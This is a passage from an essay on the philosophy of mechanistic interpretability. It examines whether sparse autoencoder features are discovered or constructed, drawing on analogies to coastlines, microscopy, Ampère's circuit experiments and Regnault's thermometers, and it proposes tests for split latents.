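where $G$ is the length of the ruler, $F$ is a constant and $D$ describes how irregular the coast is. Halving the ruler multiplies the length by $2^{D-1}$. This adds about 19% for the west coast of Britain, where $D=1.25$, but only 1.4% for the much smoother coast of South Africa, where $D=1.02$.

A ruler does not construct the coast it measures. The coast limits the length that can be measured with each ruler, and how fast that length grows as the ruler gets shorter is a fact about the coast. The second premise would be better if it allowed a discovered result to change with a setting, provided that the object and the setting together explain the change.

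The comparison also raises a problem for anyone who believes that a network has a definite list of features. Mandelbrot considers the length of a coast "usually meaningless", because there is no natural point at which to stop adding detail. The length of a circle, by contrast, is well defined. If the radius is 1, eight equal chords have a total length of 6.12, sixteen have 6.24, and the total approaches $2\pi\approx 6.28$ as more are added. The number of features in a network could be like either length. If it is like the length of a coast, the network has no definite number of features, although the features that a dictionary of a given size picks out may still be real.

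Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow and that lost parent latents can return, which suggests something more like the circle. The L1 objective would favour ever more latents in either case, so this preference is weak evidence about the network.

It is also unclear what would correspond to $D$. One candidate is Templeton and colleagues' rule for how common a concept must be before it gets its own latent, but such a rule might follow from the training text and the loss alone. Mandelbrot's exponent is informative because the same procedure gives different values for different coasts. A counterpart for autoencoders would have to differ between networks, and in particular between a trained network and a random one.

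The coastline comparison also doesn't explain why dictionaries vary with the random seed. Mandelbrot notes that with a small enough ruler, it makes no difference which end of the coast the measurement starts from, but two dictionaries of the same size can differ just because their training started from different random numbers.

Microscopes offer a second comparison, since Anthropic described dictionary size as a way to vary resolution. In microscopy, resolution is different from magnification. Hacking explains in *Microscopes*, a chapter of the 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, that magnification is worthless if it turns two separate dots into one big blur. Adding latents is more like increasing magnification, and it improves resolution only if the new latents respond to a real difference in the network. The base64 latent for readable text may well do so. The thousand random latents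 that reconstructed two clusters of points mostly fit chance variation, which is closer to enlarging a blur.

Disagreement between observers once counted against microscopes too. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, refused to allow them in the laboratory because people looking at obscure images each saw something different. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were debating whether certain globules belonged to living material or came from the instrument. The globules did come from the instrument, but tissues had real structure, and better lenses and dyes later made more of it visible.

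### Selection, distortion and convention

A setting can affect a result in at least three ways, which have different consequences for the argument.

In selection, the setting determines which part of a real structure appears. A radioautogram, for example, shows only where the radioactive atoms in a specimen are, and biologists usually have to lay it over an ordinary photograph to interpret it. The two images differ, but both are correct. To test for selection, a researcher can take a distinction that appears at one setting and look for it without using the dictionary trained at that setting, for example by changing the relevant property of the input and checking whether the network's later activity changes as expected.

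A setting distorts when it produces a false result, as the old lenses did with the globules. Researchers can test for distortion by comparing the result with something they know independently. The case is stronger if they can also predict the error from how the instrument works. Feature hedging meets this standard in artificial data, where researchers know the planted feature and can predict from the loss how far a latent tilts away from it.

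The choice between descriptions is a matter of convention when they serve equally well, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. One can test for this by translating each description into the other, then looking for any experiment on the network that would favour one of them.

Leask and colleagues' example of three colours and three shapes shows what such an experiment might look like. The dictionary of six single properties and the dictionary of nine combinations carry the same information about the input. Now suppose that a researcher can set the colour and shape in the activations and measure the effect $y$ on some output score. If the network uses colour and shape separately, with effects that add up, then

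$$y(\text{blue, square})-y(\text{red, square}) = y(\text{blue, circle})-y(\text{red, circle}).$$

For example, changing red to blue might add 2 to the score whatever the shape. If this pattern holds for all the colours, shapes and outputs, six latents are enough to describe the effects, and nine would repeat the same information. If it doesn't hold, some part of the network responds to the combination. That part could be in a later layer, so this would not prove that the layer under study has a unit for blue squares.

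These tests sort the main results roughly as follows.

| Result | Kind of dependence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that appear only in a wider dictionary | Probably selection | The smaller dictionary has no latent to spare for them |
| The three base64 latents | Probably selection | One of them follows a difference in the text that nobody was looking for |
| Latents that tile a circle | Convention | Rotating all of them together changes nothing that matters |
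| Combined latents | Convention or distortion | They are accurate as codes, but misleading if someone takes each one for a unit of the network |
| Absorption | Distortion | The obvious name is false of some words |
| Latents that change with the seed | Mixed | Some are alternative descriptions of a shared region, while others may be rare features that compete for places |

The cases of absorption and seed dependence need some qualification. Whether absorption distorts depends on the name someone gives the latent, since until then there is no claim to get wrong. When latents change with the seed, a researcher could try to predict the unstable latents in each run from those in the other. If this works in both directions, the two runs represent the same information in different ways. If one run contains information that the other lacks, the seed has affected what gets selected.

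The argument that features are constructed is strongest for convention, because the researcher's choices determine the units, though not the circle or region the units cover. It fails for selection. It reaches the wrong conclusion for distortion, because a report can be false only if there is something it misdescribes.

### Features at several resolutions

The most generous reading of feature splitting is that the broad latent and the narrow ones are all accurate. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) supports this reading with its criterion that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list.

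Suppose a picture consists of 900 black and white dots arranged in stripes, except that nine dots have the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Giving the positions of the nine exceptions takes about 90, plus a few for the rule that generates the stripes. Someone who can tolerate an error of 1% can leave out the exceptions. Both shorter descriptions capture a real pattern, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy one needs. Similarly, a small dictionary and a large one could both capture real patterns, at different levels of accuracy.

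But this criterion is easy to meet. Text has patterns of its own, so the activations of a network with random weights also have a shorter description. A pattern can therefore be real in the activations even if the network does not use it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a more ambitious case for realism. They adapt the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. They apply it twice:

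- Trained networks make very accurate predictions about new data. This would be a miracle unless their representations corresponded roughly to things in the world. So a network contains what they call an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.
- Suppose a researcher's own explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions show that those activations really are representations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

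They conclude that we should be realists about features. But how remarkable the coincidence would be depends on how often wrong explanations pass the same tests. If one dictionary in ten is right, right ones always pass, and wrong ones pass 1% of the time, then a pass raises the probability that a dictionary is right from 10% to 92%. If wrong ones pass half the time, a pass raises it only to 18%. Dictionaries with random directions do nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests, so passing those tests is weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

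Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than those tests measure. Their example of an explanation that might qualify is an account of how a network does modular arithmetic, and they acknowledge that replacing part of a model's computation with other explanations noticeably changes its performance. Support for the general approach is also unsettled. The talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* raises doubts about another no-miracles argument for AI, which its speaker had previously defended, and proposes a new one based on "quasi-representation".

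The argument does not establish uniqueness either, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that ur-explanations are unique. Two dictionaries of different sizes might both succeed, which would support both. They also agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one must choose how to measure precision. This is compatible with uniqueness if the network has one structure that can be correctly described in many ways, but then no particular list of latents is unique, only the structure.

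### Real features and a distorting tool

Another kind of realist thinks that the network has a definite set of features and that sparse autoencoders recover them inaccurately. The best evidence for this view is that absorption and hedging occur in artificial data, where researchers built in the features themselves.

Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that research on deep learning needs the concept of an artifact as well as signal and noise. An artifact comes from the way the instrument processes its input, but unlike noise it isn't random, and it can even be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph helps locate the light source, although the scene contains no flare.

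Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. When we add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. Similarly, adding latents does not remove absorption, which also carries information. If the "starts with S" latent does not fire on a common S word, that word probably has its own latent.

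Buckner also points out that whether something counts as an artifact can depend on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams, for example, deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Similarly, absorption may not matter to someone who only wants a compact code for activations, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to detect every instance of a concept.

This position has a weakness, because we can call a report false only if we have some access to the truth. For a language model, that access comes from probes and human labels, which depend on assumptions of their own. The planted features were also sparse and linear, so the experiments show how autoencoders distort such features, but not that a language model's features are sparse and linear.

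Buckner suggests three ways to identify artifacts: find out which design choices produce them, compare methods that are as different as possible, and intervene. For absorption and hedging, researchers have made good progress with the first.

Agreement between independent methods has a long history as a test of what is real. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) treats it as a general criterion. Hacking uses the example of dense bodies, small structures in blood platelets that show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical principles, so it would be a strange coincidence if both produced the same spots as artifacts.

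Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they can fail for the same reason. Suppose two methods each give a spurious result 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only 1% of the time, but if the errors all come from a shared assumption, both will be wrong together 10% of the time. Autoencoders with different architectures share several assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features are linear and sparse. TopK and JumpReLU designs also assume that a feature's activation is rarely both small and important. Absorption occurs both with an L1 penalty and with a limit on active latents, so agreement between those two designs would not reveal it.

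Comparisons with methods that don't require sparsity are more informative, and some exist, although *Case Study* claims there are none. Probes trained on labelled words largely agree with some of the letter latents, and the disagreements exposed absorption. For weekdays, both a plane found by grouping latents and one fitted directly to the activations could change a model's answers. Even these methods rely on the assumption that directions are what matter. More independent evidence would have to come from the network's weights or its behaviour.

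### Several good lists, or no complete one

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single correct decomposition. They think splitting is seen as a problem largely because researchers assume that such a decomposition exists. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without having to decide which level is the right one. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best one may depend on whether a researcher wants to control a model's outputs or detect deception.

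They also distinguish between the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, and its content, which is what it represents. In a tiled circle, the individual directions are candidates for vehicles, and they are conventional because they depend on the researcher's settings. The settings do not determine the content that the latents carry together, which is the position on the circle.

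The comparison with biology is less helpful for ordinary splits. Ion channels are parts of the mechanism that makes a neuron fire, whereas a latent for "the" in abstract algebra is a special case of a general latent for "the", not part of a mechanism that produces it. Both latents describe the same vector at the same layer. Pluralism also doesn't make a false description acceptable. The name "starts with S" fails the standard that Williams and colleagues propose, because someone relying on it would wrongly predict that the latent fires on "short".

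A more radical possibility is that even all the good lists together would leave something out. The positions so far assume that what a network has learned appears as features in its activations, but some of it may lie in how the network turns one activation into another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, attention heads rotate the curve for the character count to line it up with the curve for the line width. A dictionary could have latents for the count, the width and the end of the line, but none would represent the rotation, which is in the heads' weights.

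The results of such operations show up in later activations, so dictionaries for every layer would record their effects. But those dictionaries would not explain how the network produces the effects, or guarantee that it behaves the same way on inputs the researchers haven't tried. This is an objection to the hope for a complete list of features and does not count against any particular latent.

### Relations without fixed units

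Structural realism offers a compromise. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, defines it as the view that structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them. Philosophers developed it partly because mathematical structures have often survived a change of scientific theory when the entities the theory described have not. Applied to autoencoders, it suggests that researchers discover the relations but choose the units.

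Some of the evidence fits this well. Dictionaries that tile a circle differently can still give the same order of points and the same distances between them. In GPT-2, the unstable latents change from seed to seed, but the region they occupy stays much the same.

But an instrument can also impose relations. In a Tree SAE, a child latent never fires without its parent because the architecture prevents it. Other relations may come from the text. Months can form a circle in a network's activations just because neighbouring months tend to appear together, so the circle might reflect how people write about the calendar more than how the network computes.

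The units are also probably not all equally arbitrary. Most latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' L1 dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run. If the units were only a choice of coordinates, we would not expect so many runs to produce the same latents. The shared objective may explain some of this agreement, but it can favour particular directions only in combination with something in the activations.

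Culcu suggests that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on the same ones. This tests whether networks represent the world correctly. The argument for construction is instead about the autoencoder's description of the network, which could be wrong in the same way for every network. Culcu also classified the philosophical assumptions of five machine-learning papers and found no structural realism among them, but one person did all the classifying, and none of the papers was about sparse autoencoders.

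### What steering proves

Intervention, the last of Buckner's tests, is central to Hacking's case for believing in what microscopes show. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go through the cell wall, will find it hard to believe that the part exists only in the image.

Constructive empiricists, who follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, hold that a microscope gives us only images and that we can remain agnostic about what we can't observe without instruments (Larraín, 2024). This doubt applies to cells as much as to features, and it would remain even if every dictionary contained the same features, so it doesn't strengthen the argument that features are constructed because they depend on settings.

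The nearest equivalent of the injection is steering, in which a researcher raises or lowers a latent's activation and observes the model's output. The biologist controls the needle with a plunger visible without a microscope, but a researcher who steers depends on the autoencoder for both observation and intervention, because the intervention pushes the model's activation along the latent's own decoder direction.

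Steering can also appear to confirm a wrong description of a latent. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested latents in Llama 3.1 8B, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 29 that were both described as being about coffee. Turning up the layer 18 latent changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas and mojitos to coffee. The layer 29 latent responds to the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". Turning it down for a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and use words such as "casket".

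Both latents can steer the model, but only the first is specifically about coffee. A test that used only prompts about drinks might not have revealed the difference. Ronge and colleagues also found a latent whose description mentioned exposure to hazards and influential experiences. It fired on photographic exposure too, and turning it down suppressed that meaning.

Even with the right name, a latent that steers need not be a unit of the network. For a small push of size $s$ along a direction $d$, the output changes by about $s\,Jd$, where the matrix $J$ contains the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation vector. Because this is linear,

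$$J(a\,d_1+b\,d_2)=a\,Jd_1+b\,Jd_2 .$$

If two directions have different effects, any mixture of them also has an effect. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers are sensitive to a direction, but not that the direction is a basic part of the network's computation.

This matters when a latent has split and both the parent and one of its children can steer the model. Suppose their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The child's direction is then

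$$d_{\text{child}}=0.8\,d_{\text{parent}}+0.6\,e ,$$

where $e$ is perpendicular to the parent's direction and has length 1. For small pushes, steering with the child automatically produces 80% of the parent's effect. If a latent for "the" in abstract algebra makes the text more mathematical, most of this could come from its overlap with the general latent for "the" in mathematics.

Pushing along $e$ alone would be more informative. If this makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely relative to other mathematical words, later layers respond to the distinction that the split introduced. The equivalent remainder for the machine-learning latent should then favour words such as "dataset". If the remainders have no specific effects, the children probably add nothing to the parent's effect on the output. Chanin and colleagues did something similar when they removed the letter's direction from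 the latent for "short".

The result would still depend on having the right direction for the parent. If the parent's latent is hedging, it already contains parts of its children, and subtracting it would remove some of what the researcher wants to test. Steering strength also matters. According to *Case Study*, steering typically uses 5 to 10 times a latent's normal activation, which may put the network into states it never reaches by itself. Removing each component at its normal strength, on text where it naturally occurs, would give better evidence of whether the network uses the parent, the children or both.

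## What exploratory experimentation advises when the instrument changes the result

When a sparse autoencoder's dictionary changes with its settings, the researcher has no list of the network's features to check it against. Other sciences have been through similar periods, when experimenters could produce an effect reliably but had no theory to predict it. In *Entering New Fields*, the historian of science Steinle (1997) described how people work in such periods and called it exploratory experimentation. Beauchemin and Staley note that Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced the term independently at about the same time.

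### Rules before theories

In Steinle's account, experimenters systematically vary many conditions to work out which ones an effect requires and which only modify it, and they look for rules that hold across the variations. If they can't state a rule in their existing terms, they revise the terms. According to Elliott's *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (2007), they often finish by building an arrangement with only the necessary conditions, which makes the rule as easy to see as possible.

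An experiment from 1805 shows what can happen when nobody varies a necessary condition. Jean Hachette and Bernard Desormes floated a large battery on water to see whether the Earth's magnetism would turn it. They left its two ends unconnected and saw no effect, which encouraged physicists in France to believe that electricity doesn't act on magnets. Steinle, in *¿Experimentos románticos?*, thinks they would probably have seen an effect if they had joined the ends. The effect requires a closed circuit, whereas the size of the battery only modifies it, and Hans Christian Ørsted later found that two plates were enough.

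We can sort the results on absorption in the same way. A hierarchy of features and some pressure for sparsity seem to be indispensable, while an L1 penalty and superposition are not. Width and sparsity level modify how often absorption happens.

The work of André-Marie Ampère illustrates the revision of terms. In July 1820 Ørsted reported that a compass needle turns when a current flows through a nearby wire. Researchers across Europe repeated the experiment easily but struggled to describe it, because the usual vocabulary of attraction and repulsion didn't seem to fit. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, reports that an account of one battery, one wire and one needle often took half a page. Researchers gave every position by the points of the compass, so each account covered only one arrangement.

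Ampère was a mathematics professor in Paris with no background in electrical experiments. He first built a needle whose axis lay along the Earth's magnetic field, so that the Earth could not turn it. He then varied the battery's strength and polarity, and the needle's length, material and position around the wire. The needle always turned towards a right angle with the wire, but he had difficulty stating which of the two possible ways its north pole would point.

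Describing this with compass directions takes several rules. If the current flows north, the north pole moves west when the needle is below the wire and east when it is above. Both directions reverse if the current flows south. A vertical wire requires separate rules. Ampère replaced them all with one by imagining a person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current running from feet to head. The north pole always moves towards this person's left.

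The battery also turned the needle, but in the opposite direction. Ampère at first dealt with this by taking the current inside the battery to run opposite to the current in the wire. He soon found it simpler to define the current's direction by its circulation instead of by the battery's poles. The current then runs through the wire and back through the battery, and the rule about the left covers both. Steinle considers this the first time anyone thought of a battery and a wire as a single circuit. In a memoir published that year, Ampère then distinguished electric tension from electric current, which turns a needle and decomposes water. An unconnected battery has only tension, which explains the failure in 1805.

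The concept of a circuit came out of an attempt to state a rule more generally, without any theory of what electricity is. Individual latents can have the same drawback as the compass directions. For activations on a circle, "the angle is 40 degrees" can be true whichever dictionary is used, but "latent 3 is active" is true of only one. The idea of a feature manifold therefore helps with tiled latents somewhat as "left of the current" helped with the needle, by letting researchers state a rule that still holds when the width or seed changes.

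Soon afterwards, Ampère did a different kind of experiment. A theory about the cause of magnetism led him to expect that two spiral wires would attract or repel each other. When they didn't, he blamed friction and a weak battery. He kept the arrangement essentially the same and spent half a month's salary on the most powerful battery in Paris, which finally made the wires move. Much work on autoencoders is closer to this kind of experiment, since the researcher decides in advance what score a good dictionary should have and adjusts the settings until the dictionary reaches it.

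### How theory helps

Exploratory experimenters use theory to guide their work without setting out to test it. Elliott, following Laura Franklin, distinguishes the background theory that researchers rely on from the local theory that an experiment might test. Biologists who scan thousands of genes for a role in cell division know a lot about cells, but don't predict which genes will matter. Similarly, a researcher can learn from the derivations of absorption and hedging to vary width and sparsity, and roughly what pattern to look for, but can't use them to predict the latents of any particular model.

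Elliott's own case is the toxicology of nanoparticles, where an established rule had stopped working. Toxicologists normally measure a dose by its mass. For nanoparticles, they found that a smaller mass could do as much harm or more if its surface area was larger. Spheres of diameter $d$ and density $\rho$, with a total mass $m$, have a total surface area of

$$\frac{6m}{\rho d},$$

so particles a tenth as wide have ten times the area for the same mass. Someone who kept plotting harm against mass would see only confusion. Researchers therefore planned to measure more than a dozen properties of the particles to find out which ones predict harm.

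Dictionaries have an equivalent problem, because the setting a user chooses may not be the quantity that matters. Templeton and colleagues' rule about which concepts get a latent is simple when stated in terms of the number of latents that ever fire. It would be badly wrong for their largest dictionary if it used nominal size instead, because most of that dictionary's latents never fired.

Burian's example is the biologist Jean Brachet, who studied nucleic acids in cells. Brachet's team disturbed how cells normally worked and looked for correlations between where and when nucleic acids were present and what the cells did next. Elliott describes this as applying as many techniques as possible to one thing, more than adjusting a single experiment. For a latent, the techniques besides the sparse autoencoder would include using probes, examining neurons and changing the input text.

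Waters applies the idea to whole fields. On Waters's account, classical geneticists mostly used their theory of inheritance to trace a mutation to a gene, and so learn about whatever process the mutation had disturbed, rather than to test the theory. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders in a similar way, assuming that features are linear and sparse in order to learn about a network. But unlike the geneticists' theory, the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis isn't well supported, so findings that depend on it need to be checked by a method that doesn't assume it. Schiaffonati (2015) argues that exploration is also a better model than the controlled experiment for some experimental work in computing.

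### Thermometers that had to agree

In the first half of the nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about which thermometer to trust. Mercury and air thermometers set to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water gave different readings at other temperatures. The better fluid would be the one that expands evenly as the temperature rises, but an experimenter would already have to know the temperature to find out which one does. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It arises whenever someone infers a hidden quantity from a visible one and can't check the law connecting them without measuring the hidden quantity first. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, with latents as the visible quantity and features as the hidden one.

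In the 1840s, Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a body has only one temperature at a time. He called this comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test at high temperatures, where instruments made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers passed, and continued to agree when Regnault changed the density of the air inside them.

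For dictionaries, the type would be the architecture with its width and sparsity level, and the make would be the seed. Song and colleagues' consistency score is in effect a comparability test. The L1 dictionaries came closest to passing among those Gerasimov and colleagues had for GPT-2.

Passing the test rules out luck but not a shared error. If mercury and glass had expanded unevenly in the same way in every thermometer, all mercury thermometers would have agreed, and all could have been wrong. Likewise, L1 dictionaries could all have a latent for S that doesn't fire on "short". Agreement is also no evidence of accuracy where the procedure guarantees it. All thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them to, and archetypal dictionaries agreed partly because they started from the same cluster centres.

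A dictionary that fails the test overall may still be reliable for its more common latents. Mercury thermometers were treated this way when they disagreed with one another. Nobody decided that temperature was an artifact of the glass. Regnault concluded that mercury in glass couldn't serve as the standard at high temperatures, and people went on using it where its errors were small.

The test can also help researchers choose what to report. When dictionaries tile a circle differently, the angle passes the test but the individual latents do not, so it is better to report the angle.

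Width is a difficult case because it isn't clear whether dictionaries of different widths should agree. Regnault could assume that the density of the air in his thermometers shouldn't matter. If width is more like the length of the ruler used to measure a coastline, the readings should differ, and the useful test is whether a rule connects them. A researcher has to decide whether to expect agreement before comparing the dictionaries, since otherwise they could excuse any disagreement afterwards as a difference in resolution.

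### The experimenters' regress

Ampère's work with spirals suggests that tests like these can be circular. When the wires didn't move, he decided that the apparatus was inadequate, and when they did, he decided that it was now good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Changing Order* (1985) that this happens whenever scientists dispute a new effect. They judge an instrument by whether it gives the right results, but they need a good instrument to know which results are right. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress, and thinks that scientists escape it through negotiation and social pressure because the experiments can't settle the matter.

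The main example is a dispute over gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported signals from large aluminium bars, and several other groups built detectors and found nothing. Weber's detector was good and the others poor if the waves were there, and the reverse if they weren't, but physicists needed a good detector to find out. The same circularity arises with dictionaries, because a good dictionary is one whose latents match the network's features, and for many purposes the only list of those features comes from a dictionary.

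Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that scientists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and showed that they could find the pulses. Weber's preferred method of analysis was worse at finding them. Weber had also reported signals that coincided with those from another group's detector, but the two recordings turned out to be about four hours apart because of a time-zone error.

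Collins objects that calibration works only if the test pulse resembles the real signal, and Weber did suggest that real waves might have a different form. The objection is fair, but it changes the dispute from whether the detector is good in general to whether one kind of signal resembles another. Scientists can investigate that separately, for example by trying pulses of several forms.

Artificial data with planted features correspond to the test pulses, and they break the circle only for features like the planted ones. For a closer calibration, a researcher could plant features in a language model's real activations by adding a small vector on a chosen 1% of tokens and a second vector on a tenth of those, then train a dictionary on the result. This gives a parent and a child of known frequency and strength, alongside everything else the network represents. If the dictionary recovers the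 parent at an L0 of 200 but absorbs it at 50, the researcher has measured the instrument's error for features of that kind.

Another of Franklin's strategies uses known artifacts to check the instrument. Chemists sometimes have to dissolve a substance to record its infrared spectrum, and the solvent's spectrum then appears on top of the substance's. They know what the solvent's spectrum looks like, so seeing it gives them some confidence that the spectrometer is working. Feature absorption can serve as a similar check. In theory, absorption should increase as a dictionary gets wider or sparser. If a sweep of settings shows no such increase for a feature with frequent children, the researcher should suspect the absorption measure or the training runs before reporting a dictionary without absorption.

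Another of Franklin's strategies is to eliminate plausible alternative explanations one at a time. For latents, the most important alternative is often that the pattern comes from the text. Testing a network with random weights checks this directly.

### A procedure for one split latent

A researcher can combine these ideas into a procedure for deciding what to conclude about the network when a particular latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one.

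1. Write down the claim, and say which settings should make no difference if it is true.
2. Train dictionaries at several widths and sparsity levels, with several seeds for each combination.
3. In every dictionary, record the latents closest to the parent and to each child, by firing as well as by direction. Record also which tokens the whole group covers and what part of the activation space it spans.
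4. Repeat the search on a network with random weights, and in data with a planted parent and child.
5. Remove the parent's contribution from the model's activations, and separately remove the part of each child that doesn't overlap with the parent. Do this at normal strength, on text where the latents fire.
6. Name whatever persisted. If the individual children change but the group keeps covering the same tokens and the same part of the space, name the group.

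The range of settings in the second step should be wide, as Charles Dufay's work in the 1730s shows. Earlier researchers had listed materials that become electric when rubbed and materials that don't. By making the samples much drier and warmer, Dufay moved one material after another from the second list to the first, until almost only metals remained on the second. The boundary between the lists had mostly depended on how the researchers prepared their samples.

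Changing one setting at a time saves effort but can miss interactions between settings. For example, the best L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data depended on the width. A full grid of five widths, four sparsity levels and five seeds requires 100 dictionaries, which is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

Fewer seeds are often enough. Suppose a stable latent reappears in 95% of runs and an unstable one in 5%. A researcher who trains three more dictionaries and accepts any latent that reappears in at least two will accept over 99% of the stable latents and under 1% of the unstable ones. Latents with intermediate rates need more runs, and they made up more than a third of the total in the TopK dictionaries for GPT-2.

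A larger grid is more likely to contain a meaningless pattern by chance. If such a pattern has a 1% chance of appearing in any one dictionary, and the dictionaries are independent, it has a 63% chance of appearing in at least one of 100. Feest and Devezer (2025) complain that the usual notion of exploratory research gives no guidance on how to tell fruitful exploration from harmful exploration. To guard against chance findings, the researcher can report every dictionary in the grid, including those where the search found nothing, and can look for patterns in half of the seeds and check them in the other half.

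*Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* recommends exploring an experiment's conditions, or making its theory more precise, before trying to repeat its result. Otherwise, a failure to replicate can be hard to interpret. If a latent from one dictionary is missing from another that differs in width, architecture and seed, nobody can tell which difference is responsible.

The outcomes call for different conclusions.

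| What the researcher finds | What to report |
|---|---|
| Parent and children return in most runs, and the children's remainders have effects of their own | The parent and the children, each by name |
| The children vary, but the group covers the same tokens and the same part of the space | The family, with no claim about its members |
| The children return in most runs, but their remainders have no effect on the output | A regularity in the activations that the network may not use |
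| A child appears with one seed only, and its remainder has an effect | A candidate to look for without a dictionary |
| The same group appears in a random network | A property of the text or the tokenizer |

### The letter P

Bricken and colleagues' single-token latents looked like a mistake at first. Some latents in the small dictionaries for the one-layer model fired on a single token, such as the letter P, and apparently on every instance of it. Such a feature seemed unnecessary in the MLP, because the residual stream already carries each token's identity straight to the output, so the model can learn what usually follows a P without the MLP.

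Their explanation is that the MLP has no general feature for P. It has many features for P in different contexts, with different effects on the next token, and a small dictionary can't separate them. On this account, the odd latent was a blend of features that each make sense. In larger dictionaries, the P latent does split into latents for P in particular contexts.

As with "the" in physics text, a rival explanation is that the larger dictionary combines separate representations of the letter and the context. More width leads to more P latents under either explanation, so the width sweep doesn't distinguish them. The sparsity sweep doesn't distinguish them cleanly either, because a stronger penalty can encourage or discourage splitting.

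Varying the random seed is more informative. If the same contexts recur across runs, something in the activations favours those divisions. If one run divides P by subject and another by position in the word, while each run still covers every P, then the family of features recurs but the individual features do not. The accurate name would then be "P in context".

Single-token latents were also common in the random control, where Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights, so the parent latent for P is no evidence that the network has learned anything about P. The child latents, which depend on context, are better evidence, provided that equally specific ones don't appear in the shuffled model.

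To decide between the two explanations, a researcher can adapt the test for colours and shapes, which is unusually clean in a one-layer model. Let $y$ be what the MLP adds to the score of some next token, such as the ".S" that follows P at the end of a letter. Compare P with another letter, Q, in two contexts, the end of a letter and a list of names:

$$I=\bigl[y(\mathrm{P,\,letter})-y(\mathrm{P,\,names})\bigr]-\bigl[y(\mathrm{Q,\,letter})-y(\mathrm{Q,\,names})\bigr].$$

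If the MLP's activations are the sum of a part that depends only on the token and a part that depends only on the context, $I$ is zero. If the four values, in the order of the formula, are 4, 1, 1 and 1, then $I$ is 3, and the activations must contain something specific to P at the end of a letter.

The model has only one layer, so no later layer could have produced this interaction. The path from the MLP's activations to the output is linear apart from a rescaling, and a linear path can't create an interaction that wasn't already in the activations. The test should cover many tokens and contexts, with the pairs chosen in advance, because any one pair could be unusual.

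Bricken and colleagues base their explanation mainly on the wider dictionaries and on the different effects that the narrower P latents have on the model's predictions. The explanation is plausible, and the argument about the direct path makes it more so. But the rival explanation also predicts different effects, since a context with its own representation would affect the next token too. Values of $I$ well away from zero would strongly support Bricken and colleagues' explanation.

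### How this compares with present advice

Leask and colleagues advise choosing whichever dictionary width suits the task. This is sensible when success can be measured independently of the dictionary, for example by accuracy at sorting labelled text. It doesn't help someone trying to find out what the network represents, because there is no independent measure of which width does that best.

Song and colleagues recommend putting consistency first, which gives that second kind of task a standard with the same limits as Regnault's. Optimising for consistency could also mislead, because a researcher could raise the score by choosing a dictionary that finds only common features and loses the rare ones.

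In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile disappointing results with encouraging ones by separating two uses of autoencoders. Simpler methods often do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer, but a dictionary gives researchers thousands of candidates when they don't know what to look for. For example, researchers can use latents that predict which of two headlines gets more clicks to form hypotheses about what readers like, then test these on new headlines without the autoencoder.

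This advice is the closest to exploratory practice, and it makes several of the instrument's faults less serious. A latent that misses some instances of a concept can still draw attention to the concept. Dependence on the seed may even be useful, because each new run suggests candidates that the others missed. But failing to find a latent for a concept such as deception is only weak evidence that the network has no such feature. The advice also leaves open how to test claims about a network afterwards, and the procedure above is one way to do that.

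A fourth approach is to build scale into the theory. Work from 2026 on scale-aware interpretability takes inspiration from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at coarser and coarser scales while keeping track of how the discarded detail affects what remains. Pressure, for example, is a coarse but accurate description of a gas that does not require tracking every molecule. With a similar theory for networks, researchers could work out how the features at one resolution combine into those at the next, and how large an error they would make by ignoring the finer ones.

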